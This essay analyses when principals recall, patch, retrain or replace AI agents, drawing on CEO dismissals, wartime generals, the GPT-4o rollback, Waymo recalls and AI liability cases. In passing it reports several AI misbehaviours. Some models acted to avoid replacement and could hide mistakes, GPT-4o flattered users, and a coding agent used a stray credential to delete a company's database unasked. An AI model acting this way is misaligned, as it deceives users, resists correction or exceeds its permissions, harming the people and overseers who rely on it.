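Taylor's model implies that boards behave as if replacing a chief executive costs about $1.3 billion, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton School's business journal. Only $300 million of this is a real cost to the company, such as severance pay, search fees and disruption. Taylor calls the other $1 billion "entrenchment", meaning costs to directors rather than shareholders. Without entrenchment, his model predicts that boards would fire 13 per cent of chief executives a year. *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (Taylor, 2010) gives a more cautious figure, finding that the average board behaves as if a replacement costs shareholders at least $200 million. It also attributes most of the cost to entrenchment.

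The $300 million includes the cost of disruption, which belongs under I, so R is only part of it. Even if finding a new executive and paying off the old one cost nothing, the total would fall by less than a quarter, and boards in Taylor's model would still act as if each firing cost $1 billion or more.

Not all of the entrenchment should be treated as D, though. Some of it is the loss of a friend or business ally, and the time and stress of making a change. Other parts are much closer to disavowal. Bloxham (2011), in *Should more CEOs be fired?*, notes that directors may put their own seats at risk by firing a chief executive. After HP's board forced out Mark Hurd, his successor asked for directors to volunteer to resign. Taylor's method cannot divide the $1 billion among these motives.

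He also found that entrenchment was close to zero in the larger half of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. One explanation he offers is that directors of the biggest companies are more visible and care more about their public reputations, which could make them more willing to fire someone when times are bad. If so, publicity can make D negative, because a principal may gain from being seen to act, as Beaconsfield thought his government could have gained by acting against Frere.

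In a more recent estimate, replacement is also a small share of the total. Lyman (2025), in *Reputation, Entrenchment, and Dynamic Managerial Incentives*, used data up to 2019 on 3,627 listed North American companies and 8,191 chief executive tenures. Firing a chief executive cost about 0.7 per cent of the company's assets, or $15 million for a company of median size. Boards behaved as if it cost 4.4 per cent, or roughly $95 million. R is part of the 0.7 per cent, so it can be at most about a sixth of the cost that boards seem to have in mind.

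Slow learning also delays dismissal. Lyman estimates that after a chief executive has spent five years in office, about two-thirds of the board's original uncertainty about them remains, because luck affects profits so much. A board that fires early may lose a good executive who was unlucky. Developers can test a model on thousands of tasks in a day, so they should be able to learn faster than boards, at least about faults that show up in tests.

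Neither study measures entrenchment directly, which is a weakness of both. Lyman infers the money cost of a dismissal mainly from how profits move around a change of chief executive, then sets the entrenchment cost at whatever level makes simulated boards fire as rarely as real ones. Any error in the model can therefore end up in the estimate of entrenchment. For instance, Lyman assumes that boards can always draw a replacement from the same population of executives. If good candidates are sometimes unavailable, part of what looks like entrenchment would really be replacement cost (R).

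Undercounting is another problem with the estimates. Bloxham reports that a chief executive who retired with six months' notice would not count as forced out under Taylor's criteria, and that Taylor thinks he probably underestimated the rate of forced departures. If boards ease out many executives quietly, they are less reluctant to remove people than the estimates imply, and their remaining reluctance may be largely about doing it in public.

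### Do boards fire more readily when substitutes are easier to find?

The most direct evidence that replacement cost matters comes from comparing industries. In an industry of similar companies, a board can hire an experienced executive from a competitor. *CEO turnover and outside succession* (Parrino, 1997) found that forced departures were more likely in such industries, and so were appointments from elsewhere in the same industry. This is consistent with boards acting sooner when they have a ready substitute.

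But similar companies are also easier to compare. If five airlines face the same fuel prices and one does much worse than the others, its board has good reason to blame the chief executive. Parrino thinks poor chief executives are both easier to identify and less costly to replace in these industries, so the result can't be attributed to R alone. Fund management raises the same difficulty. Bloxham cites a 1999 study in which 15.5 per cent of mutual fund managers lost their jobs each year, far above the rate for chief executives. Fund managers may be easier to replace, but their performance is also easier to judge because their returns are public.

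Succession plans seem to offer a better test, since a board with a plan has already done much of the work of finding a successor. Celentano and Mello (2024), in *Why Do Firms Often Not Have a CEO Succession Plan?*, provide evidence that these plans reduce the losses from changing chief executives and give boards a more accurate first assessment of the successor. A lower R and a more accurate estimate of q should both make boards more willing to fire. But *Changing of the Guards*, which uses hand-collected data on public companies, finds that succession planning makes forced departures less likely.

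One possible explanation is that companies that plan ahead also choose better chief executives and so have less reason to fire them. Another is that a plan may let a board retire a failing executive on a date everyone expected, so that the departure would appear in the data as voluntary. In that case, easy replacement would have led to more removals but fewer firings. Similarly, a company that releases a new AI model every few months could drop a faulty one at the next upgrade without ever describing it as a recall.

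### American generals in the Second World War and after

The US Army seems to have become more reluctant to dismiss people. Thomas Ricks, a former Pentagon correspondent of the *Washington Post*, argued in his 2012 book *The Generals* that the army relieved failing commanders readily in the Second World War and much less readily afterwards. According to his count, reported in RealClearHistory's *The Decline of American Generals* (2012), 16 of the 155 men who commanded divisions during the war, about one in ten, lost their commands, as did at least five corps commanders. General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, gave senior commanders a few months to succeed and had them replaced if they did not.

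Marshall had worked to make substitutes available. According to History News Network, he removed at least 600 officers before the United States entered the war and promoted promising younger men in their place. Dwight Eisenhower was a colonel until September 1941 and commanded the Allied forces in North Africa the following year. So R was probably low for Marshall. He did dismiss people often, which fits the simple prediction that easy replacement leads to more dismissals.

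However, D was also low. Stars and Stripes notes that some of the generals Marshall removed were wrong for the job and got another chance to lead. Terry Allen, for example, was relieved after commanding the 1st Infantry Division successfully in Sicily (Michigan Public, *Ricks*, 2012). He and his deputy, Theodore Roosevelt Jr., both later served well with other divisions (The Washington Times, 2012). When a relieved general can command again within a year or so, his relief reflects much less badly on him and on whoever appointed him.

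The change after the war is harder to explain by R, because the army still had plenty of ambitious colonels. The Washington Times reports that since the Korean War, senior civilians have been the ones to remove generals, as when President Truman dismissed Douglas MacArthur. Stars and Stripes adds that these civilians rarely remove anyone below the highest rank of four stars. A president who dismisses a famous general makes national news and has to defend the decision, whereas Marshall could treat most of his dismissals as army business. D therefore seems to have risen while R stayed about the same.

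The comparison is loose. The United States had more to lose in 1943 than in its later wars, so L may have fallen as well, which would raise the threshold without any change in costs. The Claremont Review of Books also objects that, by Ricks's own account, many later commanders were fired or rotated out of their posts. Rotation matters for the decision rule because removing a weak general who is due to go home in three months avoids only three months of harm, so his superiors may reasonably wait for him to leave.

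### Dismissal as a threat

The possibility of dismissal can also change how an agent behaves while it still has the job. Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz set out the best-known version of this argument in 1984. An employer can't watch a worker all the time, so the worker weighs the effort he would save by slacking against the chance that the employer catches him, multiplied by what he would lose if dismissed. If slacking is worth 2 to him and the employer has a 10 per cent chance of catching him, he will work only if he would lose more than 20 by being dismissed.

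A worker who could immediately find an equally good job would lose nothing by being dismissed, so the threat of dismissal would have no effect on him. Shapiro and Stiglitz argued that employers respond by paying more than they would otherwise need to, which makes the job worth keeping. Higher wages also lead employers to hire fewer people, and the resulting unemployment makes dismissal more painful.

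Cheap replacement makes the threat of dismissal more believable, since a worker has little to fear from an employer who can't find anyone else. When boards are reluctant to fire, they have to rely more on performance pay to motivate chief executives. Lyman estimates that removing entrenchment would lower average pay by 9.1 per cent. Shareholders would save this money even at companies where the board never fired anyone.

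A stronger threat of dismissal does not always lead to better work. Ricks thinks the fear of losing their commands made American generals bolder. Taylor worries that if boards fired more readily, chief executives would take fewer risks and fewer talented people would want the job. Both may be right, because dismissal can do more damage to a chief executive's career than to a general's. A general such as Allen could get another division, but Taylor cites research in which dismissed chief executives who found another company to run ended up at one 90 per cent smaller.

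It is unclear whether any of this carries over to an AI model, which has no salary to lose and does not face unemployment. Dismissal could matter to a model only if training had given it goals that removal would frustrate, and developers do not generally try to do that. In tests, some models facing replacement have acted to avoid it. This tendency would be a poor basis for discipline, because an agent trying to keep its post can hide its mistakes instead of making fewer of them, as the colonial officers who wrote their own reports could.

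Principals also have less need to threaten AI agents with dismissal. An employer threatens a worker because it can't directly change what he wants, but a developer can at least try to change a model's behaviour by retraining it.

Recall is less valuable if it does not deter others. Suppose the mortgage adviser in the table's first row were a person, and dismissing him would make his colleagues more careful, which the bank values at 10. The bank should then dismiss him if p is above 0.50, rather than the 0.60 it would need without that benefit. Recalling an AI agent may bring no such benefit, and on these invented figures, losing it would matter more than the three points the bank gained from an almost free substitute.

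The threat of dismissal may still influence a model's developer, which has revenue and a reputation to lose. The developer may test its models more carefully if customers can easily leave. But the threat only works if the customer can carry it out. If a developer knows that a customer has spent two years building systems around its model, it has little reason to worry, however cheap a rival's model is.

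## What it takes to roll back, retrain or swap an AI agent

An AI agent is easy to replace only if its principal has something better to put in its place, such as an earlier version, a retrained version or another company's model. These options take very different amounts of time to install, and none is sure to remove the fault. Principals often take a milder step and leave the agent in use.

In 2023 O'Brien and colleagues drew up an early list of what a developer can do when a model already in use turns out to be dangerous. The mildest measures block particular users or admit only those on an approved list. A developer can also cap the number of requests, filter the model's answers, cut it off from other software, or forbid high-stakes uses. The most drastic is shutdown, which can mean taking the model off the market or destroying it.

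In one hypothetical example, a company's customers have built agents on its model. Journalists discover that opposition forces are using such agents to destabilise a small country's government, and other agents turn out to be collecting trade secrets. The company cuts the number of requests users can make per hour, but exempts customers such as emergency services. It lifts the limit months later, after identifying the culprits, and never replaces the model.

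O'Brien and colleagues hope that developers will be more willing to act as a precaution if they can choose from smaller measures. They also want developers to agree in advance what customers will fall back on, such as an older model or human staff, and to include the right to interrupt service in contracts. One way they mention to share the authority to pull back is Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on a production line stop it.

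### Developers' incident plans

By November 2025, at least two developers had said they could roll back a model worldwide at short notice. Both were answering a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. OpenAI described formal response plans with staff on call, and cited the GPT-4o case as proof that its rollback worked. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said it could return to a previous version everywhere within 12 hours. It had tested this in the past year, run a live drill, and put a named person in charge of emergencies.

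These are the companies' own descriptions. The institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, although some may have had private ones.

Less is public about who can order a withdrawal than about who approves a release. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a release goes ahead, and their decision then goes to the board and a separate trust. At OpenAI, an advisory group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can overrule it, and a board committee oversees those leaders. Neither arrangement is much like an Andon cord, which lets any worker on an assembly line stop production. If the same senior people must also approve withdrawals, they will often be reviewing releases they approved themselves.

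Since then, a California law, SB 53, has given some of these plans legal force. According to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. They have 15 days to report incidents such as a model deceptively subverting its controls. Anthropic has published its framework under the law. A model that flatters its users probably falls outside these categories, so developers still largely decide when to withdraw one.

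### The GPT-4o rollback

A patch usually doesn't change the model's weights, so customers can often apply one themselves. The furniture importer, for example, could lower its purchasing agent's spending limit in a few minutes. But the model keeps whatever tendency caused the problem, and that tendency may show up again in a situation the patch doesn't cover.

A developer can roll a model back only if it has kept the earlier version, and a customer can do so only if the developer still offers that version.

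OpenAI needed both a patch and a rollback in April 2025 to fix a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

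Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them had explicitly identified flattery as the problem, and the company had no release test for it. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted the good results over the testers and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

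The company took longer to discover the problem with its release than to restore the old version. The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Staff watched the early results for two days, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. They patched the system prompt that night, then rolled back the release over about a day to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

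OpenAI had meant the update to make better use of memory and more recent data, and users presumably lost those improvements along with the flattery when it was rolled back. The rollback also could not reverse anything that users had done on the model's advice, and OpenAI acknowledged that the update had encouraged impulsive actions.

After the rollback, OpenAI still had to train a better successor. The company had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for a while before the update, so the older version probably flattered users too. In its first account of the episode, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and change its training to steer the model away from flattery. It later promised to test for flattery before each release, let some users try updates early, and block a release over bad behaviour even when the metrics looked good.

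### Retraining

Retraining takes longer because the developer has to work out what caused the behaviour, then change the training data or the rewards, train the model again, and test the result. Some developers let customers train a version further on their own examples, but customers usually can't see or change the original training.

The main difficulty in retraining an agent is knowing whether the correction will hold in situations the training did not include. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried several ways of improving older Claude models that misbehaved in a test built on fictional dilemmas. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its test score but not its results in separate audits. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked much better and cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though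 giving advice is quite different from acting. Documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did stories about AIs behaving well.

Retraining can work, but the most obvious method may give false reassurance. A developer that trains the agent on the reported incidents, then tests it on similar ones, is likely to conclude that it has fixed the agent, even if it still misbehaves in other situations. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

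In the decision rule, a retrained agent is a substitute with its own probability of causing harm, q. Suppose the bank believes retraining has lowered its mortgage adviser's q to 0.1, when it is actually 0.5. If the old agent's probability of causing harm was also 0.5, the bank has paid for a recall and gained nothing. It may be worse off than that, because staff who believe the fault is gone will probably stop looking for it.

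### Substitutes with the same fault

A customer that swaps models has to choose a new one, test it on the customer's own work, and give it the instructions, records and access that the old one had. The customer can then move the work to the new model, perhaps keeping the old one available for a few weeks. How long this takes depends mostly on what the customer has built around the old model, as the Pentagon found with Claude.

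A new model may still have the old fault, especially if it comes from the same developer, because successive versions often learn from much the same data and rewards. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer may have to withdraw earlier versions too, if it isn't clear that going back to one would solve the problem, and they recommend warning other companies whose models might be affected. A rival's model is a safer choice, but it could have the same fault. If thumbs-up ratings encourage flattery at OpenAI, they could do so at any developer that relies on them.

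The same difficulty arises with self-driving cars. In April 2026 an empty robotaxi belonging to Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, detected a flooded stretch of road and slowed but did not stop. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car safety regulator, the resulting recall covered both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving software, with dates going back to March 2022. Moving every car to the newer generation would not have removed the fault, and going back to last year's software probably wouldn't have either.

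### Removing every copy

When a developer withdraws a model, it also withdraws the copies that were doing good work. Suppose the bank's adviser gives bad advice only to self-employed customers, who make up 5% of the people it serves. Removing the adviser protects them, but the other 95% lose a service that suited them. Everyone who relied on two of Anthropic's most advanced models lost a service in this way when the US government forced the company to withdraw them in June 2026.

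The bank would probably do better to send its self-employed customers to human staff and let the agent advise everyone else. O'Brien and colleagues call this a use-case restriction, and it works if the bank can tell in advance where the agent will fail. It would not have worked for the GPT-4o update, because flattery could turn up in almost any conversation.

A developer cannot recall weights that it has published or that someone has stolen. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, people use a leaked model to design attacks on a second company's model, which then gives out dangerous biological information. The second company cannot patch its filters quickly enough and has to shut its own model down, while the leaked model stays in circulation.

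### When a patch takes the place of a recall

The decision rule in the previous section compared recalling an agent with leaving it alone. Patching adds another option. Suppose a patch costs k and lowers the probability of harm from p to r, while a recall costs K in total and lowers it to q. Recall is then better than the patch only if

(r − q)L > K − k

In the mortgage adviser example, the invented figures in the first row of the earlier table set L at 100, K at 50 and q at 0.1. If p is 0.7, recalling the agent saves the bank 60 in expected harm and costs 50, for a net gain of 10. If the bank could instead add a filter at a cost of 2, the filter would be the better choice if it brought the probability of harm below 0.58. Cutting that probability by less than a fifth could therefore be enough to stop the bank from recalling the agent.

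Easy replacement may not make principals quicker to recall AI agents, because the technology that lets a developer install a new version in a day also lets it install a patch in an hour. An easier substitution may hardly change K, but an easy patch changes the comparison a lot. Principals could therefore intervene earlier than a colonial ministry would have, without removing agents more often.

It is often sensible to patch an agent first and recall it if the patch fails. OpenAI did this over a single night. This is riskier when the patch hides the symptoms, because fewer complaints reach the people who would order the recall.

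### Software recalls of cars

Carmakers have for years been able to fix some defects by sending new software over the internet. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must still notify NHTSA and the affected drivers, as The Conversation's *What are automotive over-the-air updates?* explains. Lawyers call this a recall, although the car stays with its owner and may remain in use throughout. In effect, the manufacturer must publicly admit the defect even when a patch fixes it. Bloomberg Law's *Over-the-air recalls carry legal risks for auto manufacturers* adds that owners may hear about a recall well after the fix is complete.

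Manufacturers have to admit a defect only if it affects safety. Stanford CIS (2024), an internet law centre, notes that a manufacturer improving a car that is already reasonably safe can use a service bulletin or a "customer satisfaction" campaign instead of a recall. That gives manufacturers a reason to describe a fix as an improvement, and the centre expects more disputes over which fixes count as improvements.

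Software problems accounted for 82 of 356 American recalls in 2023, or about 23 per cent, according to TechSpot. Manufacturers sometimes update software instead of repairing hardware. Jaguar, for instance, responded to battery fires in its I-Pace with an update that limited the battery's capacity.

No study seems to isolate the effect of remote updates on how often manufacturers recall cars. The closest is Slaats's *Does New Technology Impact Product Recalls?*, which instead examines the amount of technology in a car and whether luxury brands suffer for having more of it. A simple count of recalls can't isolate the effect, because cars that receive remote updates also contain more software that can go wrong. That would raise the number of recalls even if manufacturers were no more willing to order them.

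Waymo's recalls are more informative about timing. The company owns all the affected cars, so it doesn't have to persuade anyone to install a fix, and it has to give NHTSA a dated account of each decision.

| Fault | Earliest event listed | Limits on driving | Fix on all cars | Recall report filed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | 22 September 2025 | None listed | 17 November 2025 | 10 December 2025 |
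| Entering flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | Same day | Still in development at filing | 6 May 2026 |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026 | April, and again on 19 May | 29 June 2026 | 2 July 2026 |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a fault in a Waymo software release dated 20 August 2025. The software sometimes treated a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo's engineers traced the fault in October, and on 30 October a company committee decided to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule. Waymo's Safety Board did not decide on a recall until 2 December, two weeks after every car had the fix. An earlier recall also came after the fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, on collisions with gates and chains, covers software that Waymo had replaced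 in November 2024.

Waymo's cars kept driving near schools while the fix was being sent. Police issued 12 citations over the fault between late September and 14 November. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop driving while children were arriving and leaving. On 24 November, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it had done so or planned to. Waymo believed that its cars were now better than human drivers at stopping for school buses. But the district reported five more incidents after the update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

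The fix may not have worked. The NTSB, a federal agency that investigates accidents, is looking into another Austin incident, from January 2026. In November 2026 NHTSA began to review whether the update had been adequate, and said that most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo finished installing it (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). The review is not a finding against Waymo, which says it has had no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). Still, a patch that everyone expected to work seems to have taken the place of a stronger measure for about a year.

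Waymo pulled back much faster in the other two cases. It restricted driving near possible floods on the same day as a single incident involving an empty car. On 18 May 2026 seven of its cars drove into freeway construction zones around San Francisco, and the next day it restricted freeway driving until it could find and deal with the causes. These low thresholds suggest that a principal will act on limited evidence when it can withdraw an agent from part of its work and put it back later. Keeping off a few wet roads probably disrupted Waymo's service very little, whereas keeping away from schools would have interrupted it twice every school day.

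Waymo also returned its cars to freeways quickly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) shows freeway driving resuming from 25 June, nine days after Waymo started installing the new software. In November, three cars entered a construction closure south of San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing repeated incursions despite the earlier corrections. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo pointed out that nobody had been hurt and no cars had collided in the construction zone, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

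The order applied only to California, but Waymo stopped freeway driving everywhere. It was Waymo's second halt on the state's freeways in a year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, lists five areas that had freeway service, including Phoenix and Miami. A fault in shared software gives a company good reason to stop all its cars, even in cities with no recent incidents. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that Waymo filed two more recalls within days and was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem.

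### Does an easy undo lead to earlier release?

In theory, ease of replacement should make principals more willing to recall an AI agent. It should also make developers more willing to release an update that might be faulty. Suppose a sound update is worth 10 units to a developer over a year, while a faulty one that stays in use does 100 units of harm. A developer that could never withdraw the update should release it only if the chance of a fault is below about 9 per cent. If the developer could notice a fault and roll back within days, so that a bad release did 1 unit of harm and cost 3 to reverse, it should accept a chance of up to about 71 per cent. Accepting that risk is not reckless if the harm stops at 1 unit, but the developer may notice the fault late, or the harm from those few days may be permanent.

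The GPT-4o case fits this reasoning, since OpenAI released an update that some of its testers had doubts about and withdrew it within a week. OpenAI had also made five major updates to the model in the model's first year. But OpenAI says it released the update because test results were good, and does not mention how easily it could reverse it. It might have released the update even if it could not reverse it.

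Some evidence counts against the idea that an easy undo encourages early release. OpenAI responded to the episode by making releases harder to approve, even though the rollback had worked. Waymo can update its whole fleet remotely, yet Paoletto reports that it still runs closed-course trials and phased tests on public roads before it expands. Waymo has more reason for caution than a chatbot company, however, because a rollback can't undo a crash. A better test would compare developers that keep control of their models with those that publish the weights. If an easy undo does encourage early release, those that publish the weights should test for longer, other things being equal. Nobody seems to have made that comparison.

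Even less is known about whether principals delegate more when delegation is easy to undo. Waymo's recall reports covered 3,067 cars with fifth-generation software in December 2025 and 3,871 in July 2026. Repeated recalls did not stop it from expanding, but demand for rides could explain the expansion just as well as easy fixes could. O'Brien and colleagues see a risk in relying on fallbacks, and suggest that in some areas, such as the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, it may be safer to limit the model's role from the start. The same applies to smaller decisions that are hard to reverse, such as signing the furniture importer's timber contracts.

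## What it costs an owner to disown an AI agent

A developer that can restore last week's model in a day may still have to explain why it needed to. Colonial ministers disliked explaining a recall because officers had friends at home, national honour was involved, and recalling an officer meant admitting that control had been lost or money and lives wasted. Companies that own or use AI agents face some of these pressures, though not all apply equally.

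### The users who defended GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reports that one student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Altman restored GPT-4o for paying users (*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, 2026). Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that he did so within 24 hours, while Lai says only that it took days.

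Lai analysed 1,482 English-language posts from that first week or so. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work. Some users objected mainly to having no choice. Of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced", about half also made claims about users' rights, compared with about 15 per cent of the rest. The group is small, and all 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts, but the difference suggests that some of the anger was about how OpenAI removed the model.

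The second time, OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from 6,270 accounts between August and March and found that posting peaked around the retirement. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users were "revolting", but this time the company did not reverse its decision. In its notice of 29 January, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that feedback from the model's supporters had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

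The 0.1 per cent figure probably understates how many people wanted the model. OpenAI had restored it only for paying users, so if the figure covers all users, most of them could not have chosen it. Even so, 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 is half a million people, although daily and weekly counts are not directly comparable.

GPT-4o's supporters won it another six months and got some changes made to its successors. An officer's supporters could often do more, because they sat in Parliament or knew people who did, and ministers needed their votes. ChatGPT's users could complain or cancel their subscriptions. A company has less to fear from angry customers if they are likely to stay, and few of these users seem to have planned to leave. Only 2.3 per cent of the posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives. Lai suggests that many users thought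 their companion existed only inside ChatGPT, so they had nowhere else to take it.

OpenAI described the first removal as progress and explained the second mainly by low use, without presenting either as a recall. But the company had concerns about GPT-4o. Wu notes that it listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements, and that a member of its technical staff publicly called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model". Many users also wanted to keep the warmth behind that reliance. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 per cent mentioned trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship.

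An agent can therefore gain defenders through a fault that users enjoy, much as Cherniaev became popular by taking a city without orders. Users are unlikely to defend a model that deletes their files.

OpenAI also limited GPT-4o's role in a less visible way, while still letting users select it. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch models in the middle of a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had picked. Users noticed, and Wu found that 8 per cent of the posts were mainly about this kind of intervention.

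### Honour and money already spent

A developer's leaders care about looking competent, as ministers did. Ministers who gave up a province had nothing better to announce in its place, but a developer's leaders can present the loss of a model as an advance. OpenAI introduced GPT-5 as its most advanced model and, during the launch, asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy.

This only works if a better successor is ready. A rollback is much harder to describe as progress, and OpenAI had to admit a mistake after its April 2025 rollback. Companies that frequently release models may therefore prefer to wait a few weeks for the next one, even if they could roll back today.

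Money already spent should matter less for a model than it did for a province, because a company can withdraw an agent and keep the software it wrote or the customers it found. The developer may also be able to keep selling the model in another form. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-4o remained available through the company's API, which lets other companies' software use its models. But Wu found that four days after the retirement, OpenAI removed the API version that tracked ChatGPT, leaving only older ones.

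### Disowning an agent in court

A government could disown an officer by telling a foreign power that he had acted without authority, and sometimes that settled the matter. A company that says the same about its AI system will probably still have to pay for any damage the system caused.

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). A man booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral relied on what the airline's chatbot told him about bereavement fares. The airline later refused his request for a partial refund. According to Business Law Today, Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said it had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. But it argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said.

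British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this as an argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called the idea "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Low, 2024) and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). The decision does not bind other courts, but later laws and rulings have mostly taken the same approach.

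Under *California Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute that the system caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or show that someone else was partly at fault. Maggy Krell, the state assembly member behind the law, cited cases in which AI had coaxed children into harming themselves (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025).

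In 2026 a Munich court went further in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. These summaries had wrongly linked two publishers to subscription traps and other dubious practices. Google argued that it had not adopted the material as its own, and that users knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both arguments, ordered Google to stop spreading the claims and made it pay 80 per cent of the legal costs (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the court's view that the summaries are "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

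German law normally makes a search engine liable for other people's content only after someone has told it about a clear violation. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains that the court treated AI Overviews differently because Google's system composes new statements instead of listing links. Google is therefore liable even before anyone complains. Google has said it will appeal the ruling, which Vetrugno dates to 28 May and Connor to 12 June. A Hamburg court also held the operator of Grok, a chatbot on X, liable for Grok's false claim that a German association received government funding (OECD, *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims*, 2026).

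Telling a court that an agent acted outside its instructions can make things worse for its principal. In April 2026, a coding agent working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, found a credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's main database (Brinsa, 2026, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*). Nobody had asked it to do this, but a customer who lost data would want to know why the agent could reach that credential. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected behaviour as evidence of inadequate safeguards. Ministers had a similar fear about disowning officers.

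Removing an agent carries less legal risk than explaining why. In US federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally stops plaintiffs from using a defendant's later safety measures to prove negligence. Withdrawing a faulty model would probably count as such a measure, but the rule does not cover a press release that admits the fault. Lawyers therefore have reason to recommend recalling the agent promptly and keeping the announcement vague.

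Legal responsibility also gives a principal more reason to recall an agent, because the principal must pay for the harm it does. In the first row of the earlier table, recalling the mortgage adviser cost the bank 50 and was worthwhile if the chance of harm was above 0.60. If the bank could blame the AI system in court and pay for only half of the 100 in harm, recall would cost as much as the most the bank could lose, so it would never recall the adviser. Even if full liability also added 10 to the cost of disavowal, the threshold would rise only to 0.70, and the bank would still recall the adviser on strong evidence.

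### Whom people blame when a machine fails

Customers and voters may be more forgiving than courts. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) tested whether delegating to a machine protects people from punishment. Each of the 149 participants solved ten logic puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's pay. The delegate was a person in one group and an algorithm in the other, and the researchers made the algorithm err as often as the people in the room. The participant whose pay was affected could reward or fine the chooser by up to €4.

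When the outcome was bad, participants were kinder to choosers who had delegated to the algorithm, giving them an average of 12.96 units, compared with 8.53 for those in the same group who had relied on their own answers. In the group with human delegates, the averages were 8.26 and 7.29, a difference that chance could easily explain. When the outcome was good, delegating made no significant difference in either group.

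This is weak evidence that machines make better scapegoats than people. The extra leniency amounted to about 44 cents. The claim also depends on the difference between the two gaps, not on one being statistically significant and the other not. That difference is about 3.5 units, and the published figures imply a standard error of about 2.7, so it too could be due to chance.

Another experiment, on advice rather than delegation, found no such protection. *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?* (Leib, Koebis and Soraperra, 2025) found that people held selfish decision-makers who had followed an AI's advice more responsible than those who had followed a person's, though the punishments did not differ.

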